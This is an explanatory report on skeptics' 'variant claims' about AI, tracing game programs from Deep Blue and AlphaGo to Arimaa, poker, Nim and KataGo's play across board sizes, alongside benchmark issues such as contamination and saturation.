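# Moving the Goalposts by Changing the Task: The Record of an Argument in AI Skepticism

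## What does it mean to move the goalposts by changing the task?

To move the goalposts is to change the standard of success after somebody has met it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase comes up when a machine masters a task that people took as a sign of intelligence and a skeptic answers that the achievement counts for less than it seems. Often the skeptic points to a slightly different task, objecting that the machine plays Go only on the standard board, recognizes only photographs like those it has already seen, or answers exam questions only in the familiar wording. In this report, the *base task* is the task the machine has mastered, a *variant* is an altered version of that task, and a *variant claim* is a statement that a machine will fail the variant. Skeptics have made variant claims about game programs, image recognition and language models, the programs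 behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, gave a good example in September 2017. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) criticizes inflated forecasts and discusses two famous victories. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Brooks wrote that people who hear of such wins imagine that the program plays as a person does, but that a good human player can adapt to "a small change in rules" and AlphaGo and Deep Blue cannot.

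Brooks did not name the change of rules, and reported no trial of one.

### Three claims in one sentence

A remark of this kind can carry at least three different claims, and people on both sides slide from one to another without noticing.

(a) This system, as it stands, fails the variant.

(b) This method cannot do the variant without retraining or new ideas.

(c) AI will not do the variant for a long time.

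Anyone with access to the program can check (a) in an afternoon. Checking (b) takes more work, because someone has to apply the same method to the variant and see how far it gets. Also, (b) covers both retraining, which may take some days of computer time, and a new idea, which may arrive next month or take decades. We can only settle (c) by waiting, and a failure today is weak evidence for it.

Taken literally, Brooks's sentence about AlphaGo and Deep Blue is an instance of (a), but the surrounding paragraphs suggest more. Brooks called machine learning "very brittle" (brittleness is a large loss of performance after a small change in the task) and wrote that each new problem needs its own specially prepared data and its own learning structure, which is (b). Earlier in the essay, Brooks gave the opinion that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the all-round flexibility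 of a person, is much further off than many pundits suppose. That is a broader claim related to (c), and a reader who finishes the essay may well think Brooks predicted that game programs would keep failing when the rules changed.

On (a), Brooks was very probably right about AlphaGo. The program had learned from records of human games and from games against itself, all under the ordinary rules, and it had no way to take in a new one. As a forecast about game programs, though, his sentence would soon have been wrong. In December 2017, three months after the essay, DeepMind described AlphaZero, which used one learning method to learn chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. By 2019 the Go program KataGo was training on boards of several sizes and under rules that varied, within a set range, from game to game. So (c) was false of machines in general. Brooks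 was partly right about (b). AlphaZero needed a separate training run for each game, as he would have expected, but it did not need a custom learning method for each.

### How a machine learns a task and how people test it

Most of the systems in this history are neural networks. A neural network is a program that consists of many simple units, which pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Nobody writes the skill into it. Engineers show it examples, compare its outputs with the right ones, and let an algorithm nudge the strengths of the connections so that the next outputs come out slightly better; after millions or billions of nudges the network has the skill, or something that passes for it. The examples are the *training data*. (Deep Blue worked differently: its chess knowledge came largely from its engineers.)

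A network can do well on its training data by memorizing them, so researchers hold some examples back as *test data*. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes splitting the data in two, letting model builders do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. This arrangement is a *benchmark*, though in practice the word covers almost any standard test. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), for example, defines a benchmark as "a collection of problems along with their correct responses".

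Benchmarks have strongly influenced the field of AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the day did no better than crude statistical methods, and the embarrassment helped bring on a long funding drought. The image benchmark ImageNet had the opposite effect in 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat every rival at classifying pictures and set off the present boom. Because benchmarks have this much influence, it matters what a good score means, and three things complicate the answer.

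One is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is tested on. In the classic arrangement there is none, because the training set and the test set are drawn at random from a single collection of photographs and so resemble each other closely. *Position* (2025), a paper defending AI competitions as a way of evaluating models, contrasts this with tests that exclude any example too similar to something in the training set. Test data that differ in kind from the training data are *out-of-distribution*. A network that learned from daytime street scenes and now has to read night-time ones faces a distribution shift, and its excellent score on more daytime scenes is little evidence of how well it will do. Nearly every variant involves some shift, which is why variant claims so often come true in the sense of (a).

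*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, and benchmark questions are on the internet too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. When researchers removed an answer option from a question and asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to supply it, GPT-4 was right 57 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had seen the exam, since some missing options can be guessed from the others, but the figure is high enough to raise suspicion. Contamination gives skeptics a legitimate reason to alter a test, because changing the numbers in a question should trip up a model that has only memorized the answer but not one that can work it out.

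The last complication is *saturation*, which happens when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of the benchmarks it studied had saturated, the older ones more often. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowds of paid workers. Keeping the test data secret gave no protection, which suggests that memorized answers are not the main reason scores reach the ceiling. A saturated test has to be replaced by a harder one, often written by the same people who build the AI systems, so new tests keep appearing whether or not skeptics ask for them.

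### Five kinds of variant

Variants differ in what they alter, and they make different demands on the machine.

- Changed size: the rules stay the same and the dimensions change, as in Go on a board of 21 by 21 lines in place of the usual 19 by 19. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of neural networks, has made a well-known claim about boards of another size.
- Changed rules: this is Brooks's case. Chess without castling would be an example, or chess with a new starting position.
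- Inputs from another source: the task is the same, and so are the right answers, but the material comes from somewhere else. A network that learned to name household objects from tidy pictures on the web has to name them in snapshots of people's actual kitchens.
- Inputs chosen to cause failure: somebody searches for, or designs, an input that makes a particular system go wrong. Such an *adversarial input* might be a photograph of a cat with its pixels altered, too slightly for anyone to see, until the network labels it a truck.
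- A fresh task for every test: no single skill carries over from one test item to the next, because each item has its own hidden rule, which the test-taker must work out from a few examples. The best-known case is ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence, in the summary of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), as efficiency in acquiring skills for which a system had no preparation.

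These kinds differ in how well retraining can fix a failure. If a Go program fails on a larger board, its builders can train it on larger boards, and they can do the same when the rules change or when the photographs come from a new source. Retraining works less well against adversarial inputs, because the person who found the last one can look for another. With fresh tasks, nobody will set the same puzzle again, so builders can only train on puzzles of that general type and hope the new ones are similar enough. A variant claim about a fresh task therefore requires more of the machine than one about board size, even when both are made together.

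The kinds also differ in how surprising a failure is. When someone has searched thousands of inputs for one that breaks a system, finding it is not very surprising, and the interesting fact is how long the search took. A failure on the first set of kitchen photos anyone happened to try is better evidence of how the system will do in other kitchens.

### The AI effect

People often confuse variant claims with the related *AI effect*, the habit of no longer counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking" (quoted in the technology blog Daring Fireball, 2016). The shortest version is a remark the computer scientist Larry Tesler made around 1970, which Douglas Hofstadter reported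 in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as Tesler's Theorem, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. According to Tesler's *CV*, he actually said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version is a joke about the label on a research field, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and so must find another name for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do.

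Chess is the standard example. It had served for decades as a stand-in for thinking, but according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, it suddenly mattered much less to the discussion once Deep Blue won. There is some experimental evidence for a related tendency. In one of five studies, which had 5,111 participants in total, Santoro and Monin had some people read an article about advances in AI and others an article about trees. Those who read about AI then rated traits that people see as uniquely human, such as having a personality or holding beliefs, as more essential to being human. The study measured a shift in what people value in themselves, not in how they judge a machine's skill, so it supports Tesler's diagnosis of the motive better than it supports McCorduck's chorus of critics.

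The AI effect redefines intelligence, while a variant claim proposes a new test. A critic who says that Deep Blue won by brute calculation rather than by thinking accepts the victory but reclassifies it, and no further game of chess will prove the critic wrong. A critic who says that Deep Blue would lose under altered rules has predicted the result of a match that somebody could stage. Brooks did both within a few lines. His remark that AlphaGo and Deep Blue had "no idea what a game actually was" is a judgment about understanding that no result on the board could refute, but a match could refute his remark about a change in rules. Variant claims can therefore be checked against later results, provided that the claimant said which variant, which system and how much retraining was allowed.

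### An accusation and its answer

Accusing a skeptic of moving the goalposts means claiming that they abandoned an agreed standard after a machine met it. Skeptics instead describe themselves as "testing whether the skill is general". *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) presents both views. It can look as though people change the definition of intelligence on purpose to exclude the latest machine, or the revisions may simply reflect a growing understanding of what intelligence is.

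The psychologist Steven Pinker has given the clearest defense of the second view. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus were arguing over whether larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop making its mistakes. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had been collecting these mistakes, and Alexander expected each new model to fix those of the one before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the wider correspondence, remarked in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) that one camp was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and the other by its abilities. Pinker argued that Marcus and Davis's questions were meant to probe the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and were never benchmarks on which the two had to rest their case. In his view, it makes no sense in science to fix a single test of a hypothesis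 permanently, because researchers build finer instruments as knowledge grows.

This is a fair account of how psychologists work, and it fits the question of how the human mind produces language. Pinker had other evidence on that question too, since GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words and children become fairly fluent in about three years. The account is a weaker defense for a skeptic who has also made a forecast. Pinker allowed that bigger models might avoid the blunders, though he doubted it, and held that even this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. Even if he was right about that, a skeptic who had said that bigger models *could not* avoid the blunders would have been wrong if they did, whatever the purpose of the questions.

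The two sides also disagree about where the goalposts originally stood. A writer in Scientific American mentions a friend who thinks that most people in 1995, shown today's systems, would have called their intelligence humanlike. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on benchmarks, which builders can often game, are not the same as real-world flexibility, which had been the point of AGI all along. On their account, the standard has not changed, and the other side has been using the wrong one.

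People can also move the goalposts openly. The organizers of ARC Prize, the competition around Chollet's puzzles, revise their benchmark each time machines catch up with it, and they announced in advance when they will stop. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that they look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" and will consider AGI to have arrived when nobody can invent such a task any more.

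## After machines won at chess, how long did other games hold out?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in May 1997. Two months later, according to Wei in *Notch one more for computers*, the New York Times put forward Go as the new game that machines could not win. Replacing a game that machines have won with a harder one is the oldest form of the variant claim, and it is easy to check because a match eventually tests it.

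### Go and the hundred-year forecast

George Johnson of The Times interviewed Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a keen follower of Go. Hut thought it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", perhaps longer, and said that a reasonably intelligent person could learn in a few months to beat every program of the time. Johnson returned to the remark in a 2016 article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted.

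Hut had good reasons. Deep Blue won by searching through its possible moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on, then scoring every position at the end of these lines and choosing the line that led to the best one. Both steps are much harder in Go, where players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead means examining some 1.5 million positions in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. Scoring is the worse problem. A chess program can roughly score a position by adding up the value of the pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and whether a group of them survives can depend on a few stones on the far side of the board. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs,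 told the Times that brute-force search was worthless for the game.

Go programmers found a way around the scoring problem about nine years later. *Monte Carlo tree search* scores a position by playing many games from it to the end, largely at random, and counting the wins, because a finished game is easy to score. It then plays more games from the moves that have done well so far. A decade after Deep Blue, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm let Go programs take on strong human players. In August 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, won a game on a small 9 by 9 board against Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's leading professionals. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, which Fuego's developers wrote, notes that the program had no knowledge of Go beyond the basic rules. On the full board, a program called Crazy Stone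 beat the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida in March 2013, but only with a head start of four stones.

AlphaGo kept the tree search used in chess and supplied what that method had lacked by adding two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5-0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4-1 in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Lee said he would not trade his single win, which came after three defeats, for anything in the world, while DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, said it would help the team find the program's weaknesses. In 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3-0.

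Hut had said it "may" take a hundred years, and it took eighteen years and eight months. This was only a guess, but it is a good example of how such guesses go wrong. He was right that programs played badly in 1997, but he could infer little from that about how fast they would improve, and nothing about a method that nobody had yet invented.

### Games chosen or built to defeat computers

Hut was talking about a game some two thousand years old or more. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed a new one, Arimaa. According to Wu, in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Kasparov's defeat motivated Syed to create a game that people could play with an ordinary chess set but that would be very difficult for computers. In 2003 he offered $10,000 for a program that could beat the best human players before 2020, and the Arimaa website expressed confidence that the game would remain "the domain of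 humans for years to come".

In Arimaa, players try to get a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board. The rules allow many possibilities both in the setup and on each turn. According to the International Computer Games Association's page *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004*, players arrange their own pieces on their first two rows as they like. Each side has 64,864,800 possible setups, so a program cannot rely on a library of memorized openings as chess programs do. A turn consists of up to four steps, which a player may divide among several pieces, and a stronger piece can push, pull or pin a weaker enemy piece. The average number of possible turns is about 17,281, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Looking just two turns ahead therefore means examining nearly 300 million positions, more than a chess program examines in looking five moves ahead.

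For some years Syed's confidence looked justified. In the first challenge match, in 2004, he played for the humans and beat the program Bomb eight games to none. Bomb was written by David Fotland, who had dismissed brute force in Go. No program won the prize until April 18, 2015, when David Wu's program Sharp beat three strong human players, winning seven games and losing two in total.

Wu's program still searched, but selectively. It had learned from records of expert games which kinds of turn strong players choose, and it used this to rank the thousands of possible turns and spend its time on the most likely ones. Wu also credits several improvements to the way it judged positions. The program came from one programmer's years of work on one game, without a new theory of intelligence or a neural network like AlphaGo's. This is fair evidence that the large number of moves had been an obstacle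 only to a particular style of search, and that a more selective search could overcome it. Syed's challenge was also well specified. He had set the game, the number of human opponents, the hardware (a standard computer) and the deadline, so there was no dispute that he had lost, with more than four years still to run.

Wu went on to write KataGo, the Go program that copes with several board sizes and rule sets.

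The Dutch game designer Christian Freeling made a bolder claim about Havannah, a game he invented. Players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the winner is the first to complete a ring, a chain joining two corners, or a chain touching three sides. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Freeling wrote in the Fall/Winter 2002 issue of the magazine *Abstract Games* that Havannah was too difficult for computers. He bet €1,000 that within ten years no program would beat him in even one game of a ten-game match on the board with ten cells to a side.

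Freeling's bet had a famous precedent. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he won in 1978 by beating a program called CHESS 4.7 in Toronto. He later lost to a computer, in 1989. Freeling also set a ten-year limit, but on much stricter terms, since a single loss would cost him the money.

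Freeling played three programs, Castro, Lajkonik and Wanderer, from October 15 to 19, 2012. "In 2012 I won 7-3 so I lost the challenge," he wrote on his games website, MindSports, adding that no abstract strategy game now seemed safe from AI. Another MindSports page notes that all three programs used Monte Carlo tree search, a method borrowed from Go programs. The method did not exist when he made the bet, and for the first few years nobody came close to winning the bet.

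Freeling's claim failed, although he remained the better player. He would have kept his money if he had bet on winning the match, as Levy did. Whether a claim about a variant held can depend on the exact terms of the bet, and people who cite the Havannah story as a machine victory usually leave out the score.

The programs caught up later. In 2020 a team at Facebook's AI laboratory released Polygames, which learns many board games by playing against itself, and reported wins over strong human players at Havannah and at Hex on a 19 by 19 board. (In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons.) People had often said that learning from self-play alone could not handle Hex at that size. Their claim was about a method and a larger board, and it proved false once someone built a suitable network.

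### Hidden cards and hidden pieces

In all these games both players see the whole board. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and for a long time the game was a natural fallback for skeptics. A program can't work out the best move from a position it doesn't fully know, and a player who always bets on good cards and never on bad ones soon reveals which kind they hold. A good strategy has to mix its choices, bluffing with the right frequency.

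The successful programs learned to do this by playing enormous numbers of hands against themselves. After each hand, the program calculates how much better it would have done with each of the other actions, then shifts its future choices toward those that would have done better. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, the average of the program's strategies provably approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, refined such a strategy during play and in January 2017 beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

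That proof does not carry over to three or more players, so the six-player game that people usually play in casinos remained a plausible holdout. It lasted about two and a half years, until July 2019, when Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, won without such a guarantee, beating professionals over 10,000 hands with five of them at the table at a time.

Stratego held out longer. Each player has forty pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent, far more hidden information than two cards. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in December 2022, won 84 percent of its games against expert human players on an online platform and reached third place in the platform's rankings. It played very well but was not clearly better than the best people. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented Ataraxos, a program far stronger than any human player, which they had trained for a few thousand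 dollars, compared with the millions spent on earlier attempts.

### Nim, where a formula wins and self-play fails

Simple games can cause trouble too. Nim, which many people learn as children with matchsticks, is played with several heaps of counters. On each turn a player removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. AlphaZero had mastered chess, shogi and Go, but in *Impartial Games*, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, Zhou and Riis (2022) found that learning in the style of AlphaZero breaks down on surprisingly small Nim boards.

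A perfect player needs only arithmetic, and the mathematician Charles Bouton published the method in 1901. Split each heap into fours, twos and ones (and eights and so on for bigger heaps), using each at most once, which is the same as writing the number in binary. Then count how many heaps contain a four, how many a two and how many a one. Take heaps of three, four and five:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
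|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The outcome depends on *parity*, whether each count is odd or even. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play, but if any is odd, that player can win by making them all even. Here only the count of twos is odd, and the only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of three. That leaves heaps of one, four and five, with two fours, no twos and two ones. Any move the opponent makes then turns at least one count odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. On an empty board every count is zero, which is even, so the first player eventually clears the board.

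Zhou and Riis built a copy of AlphaZero's learning method and trained it on Nim boards of five, six and seven heaps, the smallest starting with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. Bouton's rule gives the right answer for every position, so they could check the network's judgment. The network correctly judged who was winning about 90 percent of the time on five heaps, a little over 60 percent on six, and around 50 percent on seven, which is no better than chance. The part of the network that suggests moves also got worse as heaps were added, and on seven heaps it was almost indistinguishable from choosing at random.

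Their explanation is that a learner can pick up little from a partial view of a Nim position. A chess or Go board with one corner covered still gives some idea of who is ahead, but a Nim position with one heap covered may give none, because the hidden heap can change who is winning. A neural network normally improves in small steps, using rough hints that are right somewhat more often than wrong, and Nim offers hardly any. Self-play adds to the problem because the program labels every position in a game it won as good for it. A beginner playing another beginner wins from many lost positions, so these labels are often false. The search then relies on a network that gives it no useful guidance.

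The experiment was modest. The search tried at most 100 continuations for each move, compared with AlphaZero's 800, and the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, few enough for a laptop to solve by brute force. A bigger run might well manage seven heaps, but Zhou and Riis found that adjusting the settings helped little, and the theory of learning parity suggests that the difficulty grows quickly with the number of heaps. They put the method's practical limit at fewer than ten heaps, though they would have hoped for more than fifty.

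This is therefore good evidence for a claim about one method, but not evidence that AI cannot play Nim. A few lines of code applying Bouton's rule can play perfectly on any board, and a present-day language model can write them. The failure also matters for the games that self-play has mastered. Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which wins from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can steer every game into positions it knows. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open program modeled on AlphaZero, on a chess position constructed to imitate a small game of Nim. Its network at first ranks a losing pawn move highest, although a few steps of search correct the error. In another position, from a real game against the program Stockfish, Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million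 positions.

AlphaZero's victories showed that it was a champion, but a critic can accept this and still say that it would stumble in unusual positions. People who attack Go programs deliberately look for such positions.

### Giving the human a head start

The changes described so far all made the game harder for the machine. In Go and chess, programs have long been too strong for anyone to play as equals, so organizers now change the game to help the human player.

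In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He played Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move. This head start is worth about 17 points, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *Korean Player Shin Jinseo Beats the AI KataGo!* (2026), and professionals often win by only two or three. Even so, Shin lost the first game on July 17, resigning after 245 moves. In *Ten Years After Lee Sedol*, Lee Bok-jin (2026) wrote of a wall that even Shin could not get over.

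Shin won the second game on July 19 by four and a half points. He began with a long, well-studied sequence in one corner that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Two days later he avoided fights, added quietly to his territory, and won the third game by eleven and a half points, taking the match 2-1. Lee Geon (2026), in *'A Human Beat AI'*, reports that Shin was the first professional to win two official games in a row against KataGo at this handicap since Go programs became so strong.

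The conditions favored Shin in other ways. He had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within twenty seconds and could not calculate during his turns. It ran on four graphics cards of a type that went on sale in 2020. People in the Go world had still expected him to lose, and according to Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Player Beats AI* (2026), they would have counted a single win as a success.

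The result is impressive. Under these conditions, the best human player is around two stones weaker than KataGo. In 2013, the machine needed the handicap, when Crazy Stone took four stones to beat a former Japanese champion. Some of the coverage claimed more. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* did not mention the handicap, and Guancha cites the Yonhap news agency's view that the win proved people could still compete with the strongest AI. They can with two extra stones, but treating this as an answer to AlphaGo's victory moves the goalposts in the human's favor, as does demanding a different board.

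Chess players use heavier handicaps. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5-1 when it started each game without one of its knights, normally a decisive disadvantage between strong players. Within five years, an adapted version of Leela Chess Zero was regularly beating grandmasters in fast games with the same handicap.

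## Can a game program cope with a different board or changed rules?

In January 2018, a month after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, Gary Marcus replied with *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018). He accepted that the program played superbly, but he objected to DeepMind's statement that its Go programs had learned from a blank slate. He argued that they owed much of their strength to structure engineers had built in, and he thought some of that structure was too narrow. A person who learned Go on the usual board can play on a larger or smaller one, he wrote, whereas AlphaZero "might need to be retrained from scratch" for a board of another size or shape, or for another goal, such as losing instead of winning.

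Marcus's reason is that nobody is born knowing a board size or the rules of a game, so nothing ties a person to one board. But AlphaZero was set up for one game on a board of one specific size before it learned anything. He added that a person could answer questions about a position (is it symmetrical? where should I play to lose territory on purpose?) and quickly learn a new game, and that AlphaZero could do neither.

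Marcus's claim about variants is better than Brooks's remark about changed rules a few months earlier. Marcus named the system, the variants and the amount of retraining, so anyone can check his claim against how DeepMind built the program.

### Why a network for one board does not fit another

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero, takes in a position as a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19, that mark where the stones are, where they were over the previous seven moves, and whose turn it is. The grids pass through several dozen *convolutional layers*. Each layer computes a new number for each point of the board from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbors, using the same *weights* (the adjustable strengths of the network's connections) everywhere. KataGo's developer explained in an online forum thread, *Large board go (21x21 and up)*, that because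 the same rule applies at every point, it works however many points there are. Each of AlphaGo Zero's main layers turns 256 grids into 256 new ones, which takes 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights whether the board has 19 lines or 50.

The difficulty comes at the end, when the network has to choose a move. It needs 362 outputs, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. AlphaGo Zero condenses the position into two grids and then connects every number in them to every output, and each of these connections has a weight of its own. The size of this layer therefore depends on the board:

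| Board | Inputs | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 × 19 | 2 × 361 = 722 | 361 + 1 = 362 | 261,364 |
| 25 × 25 | 2 × 625 = 1,250 | 625 + 1 = 626 | 782,500 |

On the larger board, more than half a million weights would be untrained. The trained weights would be of little use too, because each belongs to a particular pair of points, and a point near the edge of a small board may be far from the edge of a big one. The layers that estimate who is winning have the same problem, with 361 × 256 = 92,416 weights on the usual board and 160,000 on the larger one.

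Marcus was therefore right about this design. Neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaZero's Go network can play a single move on a 25 by 25 board. The chess and shogi networks were a little more flexible. According to DeepMind's description, which a poster quotes in *A0 policy head ambiguity*, a thread on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, AlphaZero chose its moves in those two games through a convolution. But its estimate of who was winning still depended on the size of the board.

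Even so, "from scratch" was probably too strong. In the smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two versions, the convolutional layers hold about 22.5 million weights, and the two layers tied to the board size hold about 354,000, less than 2 percent of the total. An engineer could in principle have replaced those two layers, kept the rest and trained the result further.

The other half of the claim is about playing to lose. Here all the weights fit, but they were trained to estimate AlphaZero's chance of winning when both sides try to win. Reversing that estimate would be enough to lose on purpose to a normal opponent, which is easy anyway. If both players were trying to lose, the estimate would be misleading from the first move, because the opponent's good replies would be different. AlphaZero would indeed need more training for that.

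### Networks that move between boards

Learning from self-play doesn't require a final layer of fixed size. Later in 2018, *A Transferable Neural Network for Hex*, by Gao, Yan and colleagues at the University of Alberta, described a network that removed most of this restriction. It has three outputs: a score for each possible move, an estimate of the result after each move, and a single estimate of who is winning. The first two use only convolutions, so they work on boards of any size. The third depends on board size through 169 of the network's roughly 186,000 weights on a 13 by 13 board, and the team switched it off on every board except the one the network had trained on.

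They then trained one copy on games from 13 by 13 boards and another on games from 9 by 9 boards, and had each play MoHex 2.0, an established Hex program, on five board sizes. Both sides tried 10,000 continuations for each move. A match consisted of two games for every possible opening move, or 162 games on the smallest board and 338 on the largest. The table gives the percentage of games the new program won after 100 passes through the training data.

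| Board | Trained on 13 × 13 | Trained on 9 × 9 | Trained on 9 × 9, move scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 70.5 |
| 11 × 11 | 76.4 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| 12 × 12 | 75.7 | 58.0 | 67.4 |
| 13 × 13 | 74.9 | 54.1 | 63.5 |

Moving to a smaller board hardly reduced performance, but moving to a larger one reduced it a good deal, and on the 13 by 13 board the network trained only on 9 by 9 games was barely ahead. The last column shows the results when the team kept the network's move scores but evaluated positions with MoHex's older method of playing them out to the end. This improved the results on the larger boards, so some of the loss came from the network's position evaluations, which carried over to a larger board less well than its move scores.

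Gao and colleagues also trained the 9 by 9 network further on 13 by 13 games. It reached a win rate of 72.4 percent after ten passes through the data, while a network that started from random weights needed more than forty. This is direct evidence against the "from scratch" part of Marcus's worry, at least in Hex and for a modest change in board size.

### One network for eleven board sizes

David Wu released KataGo in early 2019, about thirteen months after Marcus's paper. It plays Go on every board size from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 with a single set of weights. Wu describes the method in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

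Two changes made the network independent of board size. The move scores come from a convolution, which produces one score per point on any board. Passing has no point of its own, so its score comes from averages over the whole board. To estimate who is winning, the network reduces each of 32 grids to three numbers, including its average, before any fully connected layer. This gives 96 numbers on a board of any size, so the layer that receives them never has to change. The network also multiplies one of the averages by a factor that runs from −0.5 on a 9 by 9 board to +0.5 on a 19 by 19 board, so that it can judge the same pattern differently on small and large boards.

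Training on all the sizes together raised a further problem, because a graphics card processes many positions at once and they must all have the same dimensions. Wu therefore puts a 9 by 9 board into one corner of a 19 by 19 frame and fills the rest with zeros. But points just outside the small board have real points as neighbors, so a convolution gives them nonzero values, and the next convolution carries those values back across the edge. The network's values near the edge would then differ from those it would compute on a real 9 by 9 board.

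Wu's remedy is a *mask*, an extra grid with a 1 at every point on the board and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying by the mask after each convolution sets to zero any values that have leaked past the edge. KataGo also uses the mask to compute averages, adding up only the on-board values and dividing by the number of ones in the mask. On a 9 by 9 board, which has 81 points, dividing by all 361 points in the frame would shrink the average to 22 percent of its true value.

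KataGo trains on larger boards more often than smaller ones. It picks the board size for each self-play game at random, with weights that rise by one per size, from 1 for 9 by 9 to 10 for 18 by 18. The standard 19 by 19 board would get 11 on this pattern, but because people care most about that size, Wu raised its weight to 33, and later in training to 55 and then 110. The standard board therefore accounts for three in eight games at first, then half, then two thirds.

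To measure what KataGo lost by training on several board sizes, Wu ran a shorter experiment in which a copy trained on 19 by 19 only. The specialist learned slightly more slowly at first, presumably because tactics from small boards are quick to learn and carry over to large ones. Later it became slightly stronger than the generalist on the standard board, and the gap grew with time. Wu suggests that skill on small boards takes up some of a network's limited capacity. The loss was small, and after about a week of training on some thirty graphics cards, the generalist played at the level of a strong professional or perhaps just above.

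Wu did not think the trick was difficult, and suspected that somebody might already be using it. A Chinese program called Golaxy could already play on several board sizes, although its makers had not published their method. Wu's program learned in essentially the same way as AlphaZero. Marcus's claim about board size still holds for AlphaZero, but anyone who read it as a limit on programs that learn from self-play was wrong within about a year.

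These results fit well with his broader argument that learning systems succeed when engineers build in the right structure. His prime example was convolution, which let most of a network's weights work on any board. Wu solved the remaining problem by building in more structure.

### Boards larger than any in training

A skeptic can object that KataGo had trained on every size it played, while a person needs no special training for a 21 by 21 board. Answering this requires a test on a board size the network never trained on. In 2020 KataGo's developer released a side version that accepts boards of up to 29 by 29. In the release notes, *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, the developer warned that the networks had never trained above 19 by 19, so they might estimate the score less accurately and fail to see whether a very large group of stones was safe. In practice, the developer wrote, the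 networks still seemed "very, very strong". Their output turned crazy only on boards of 40, 50 or 60 lines.

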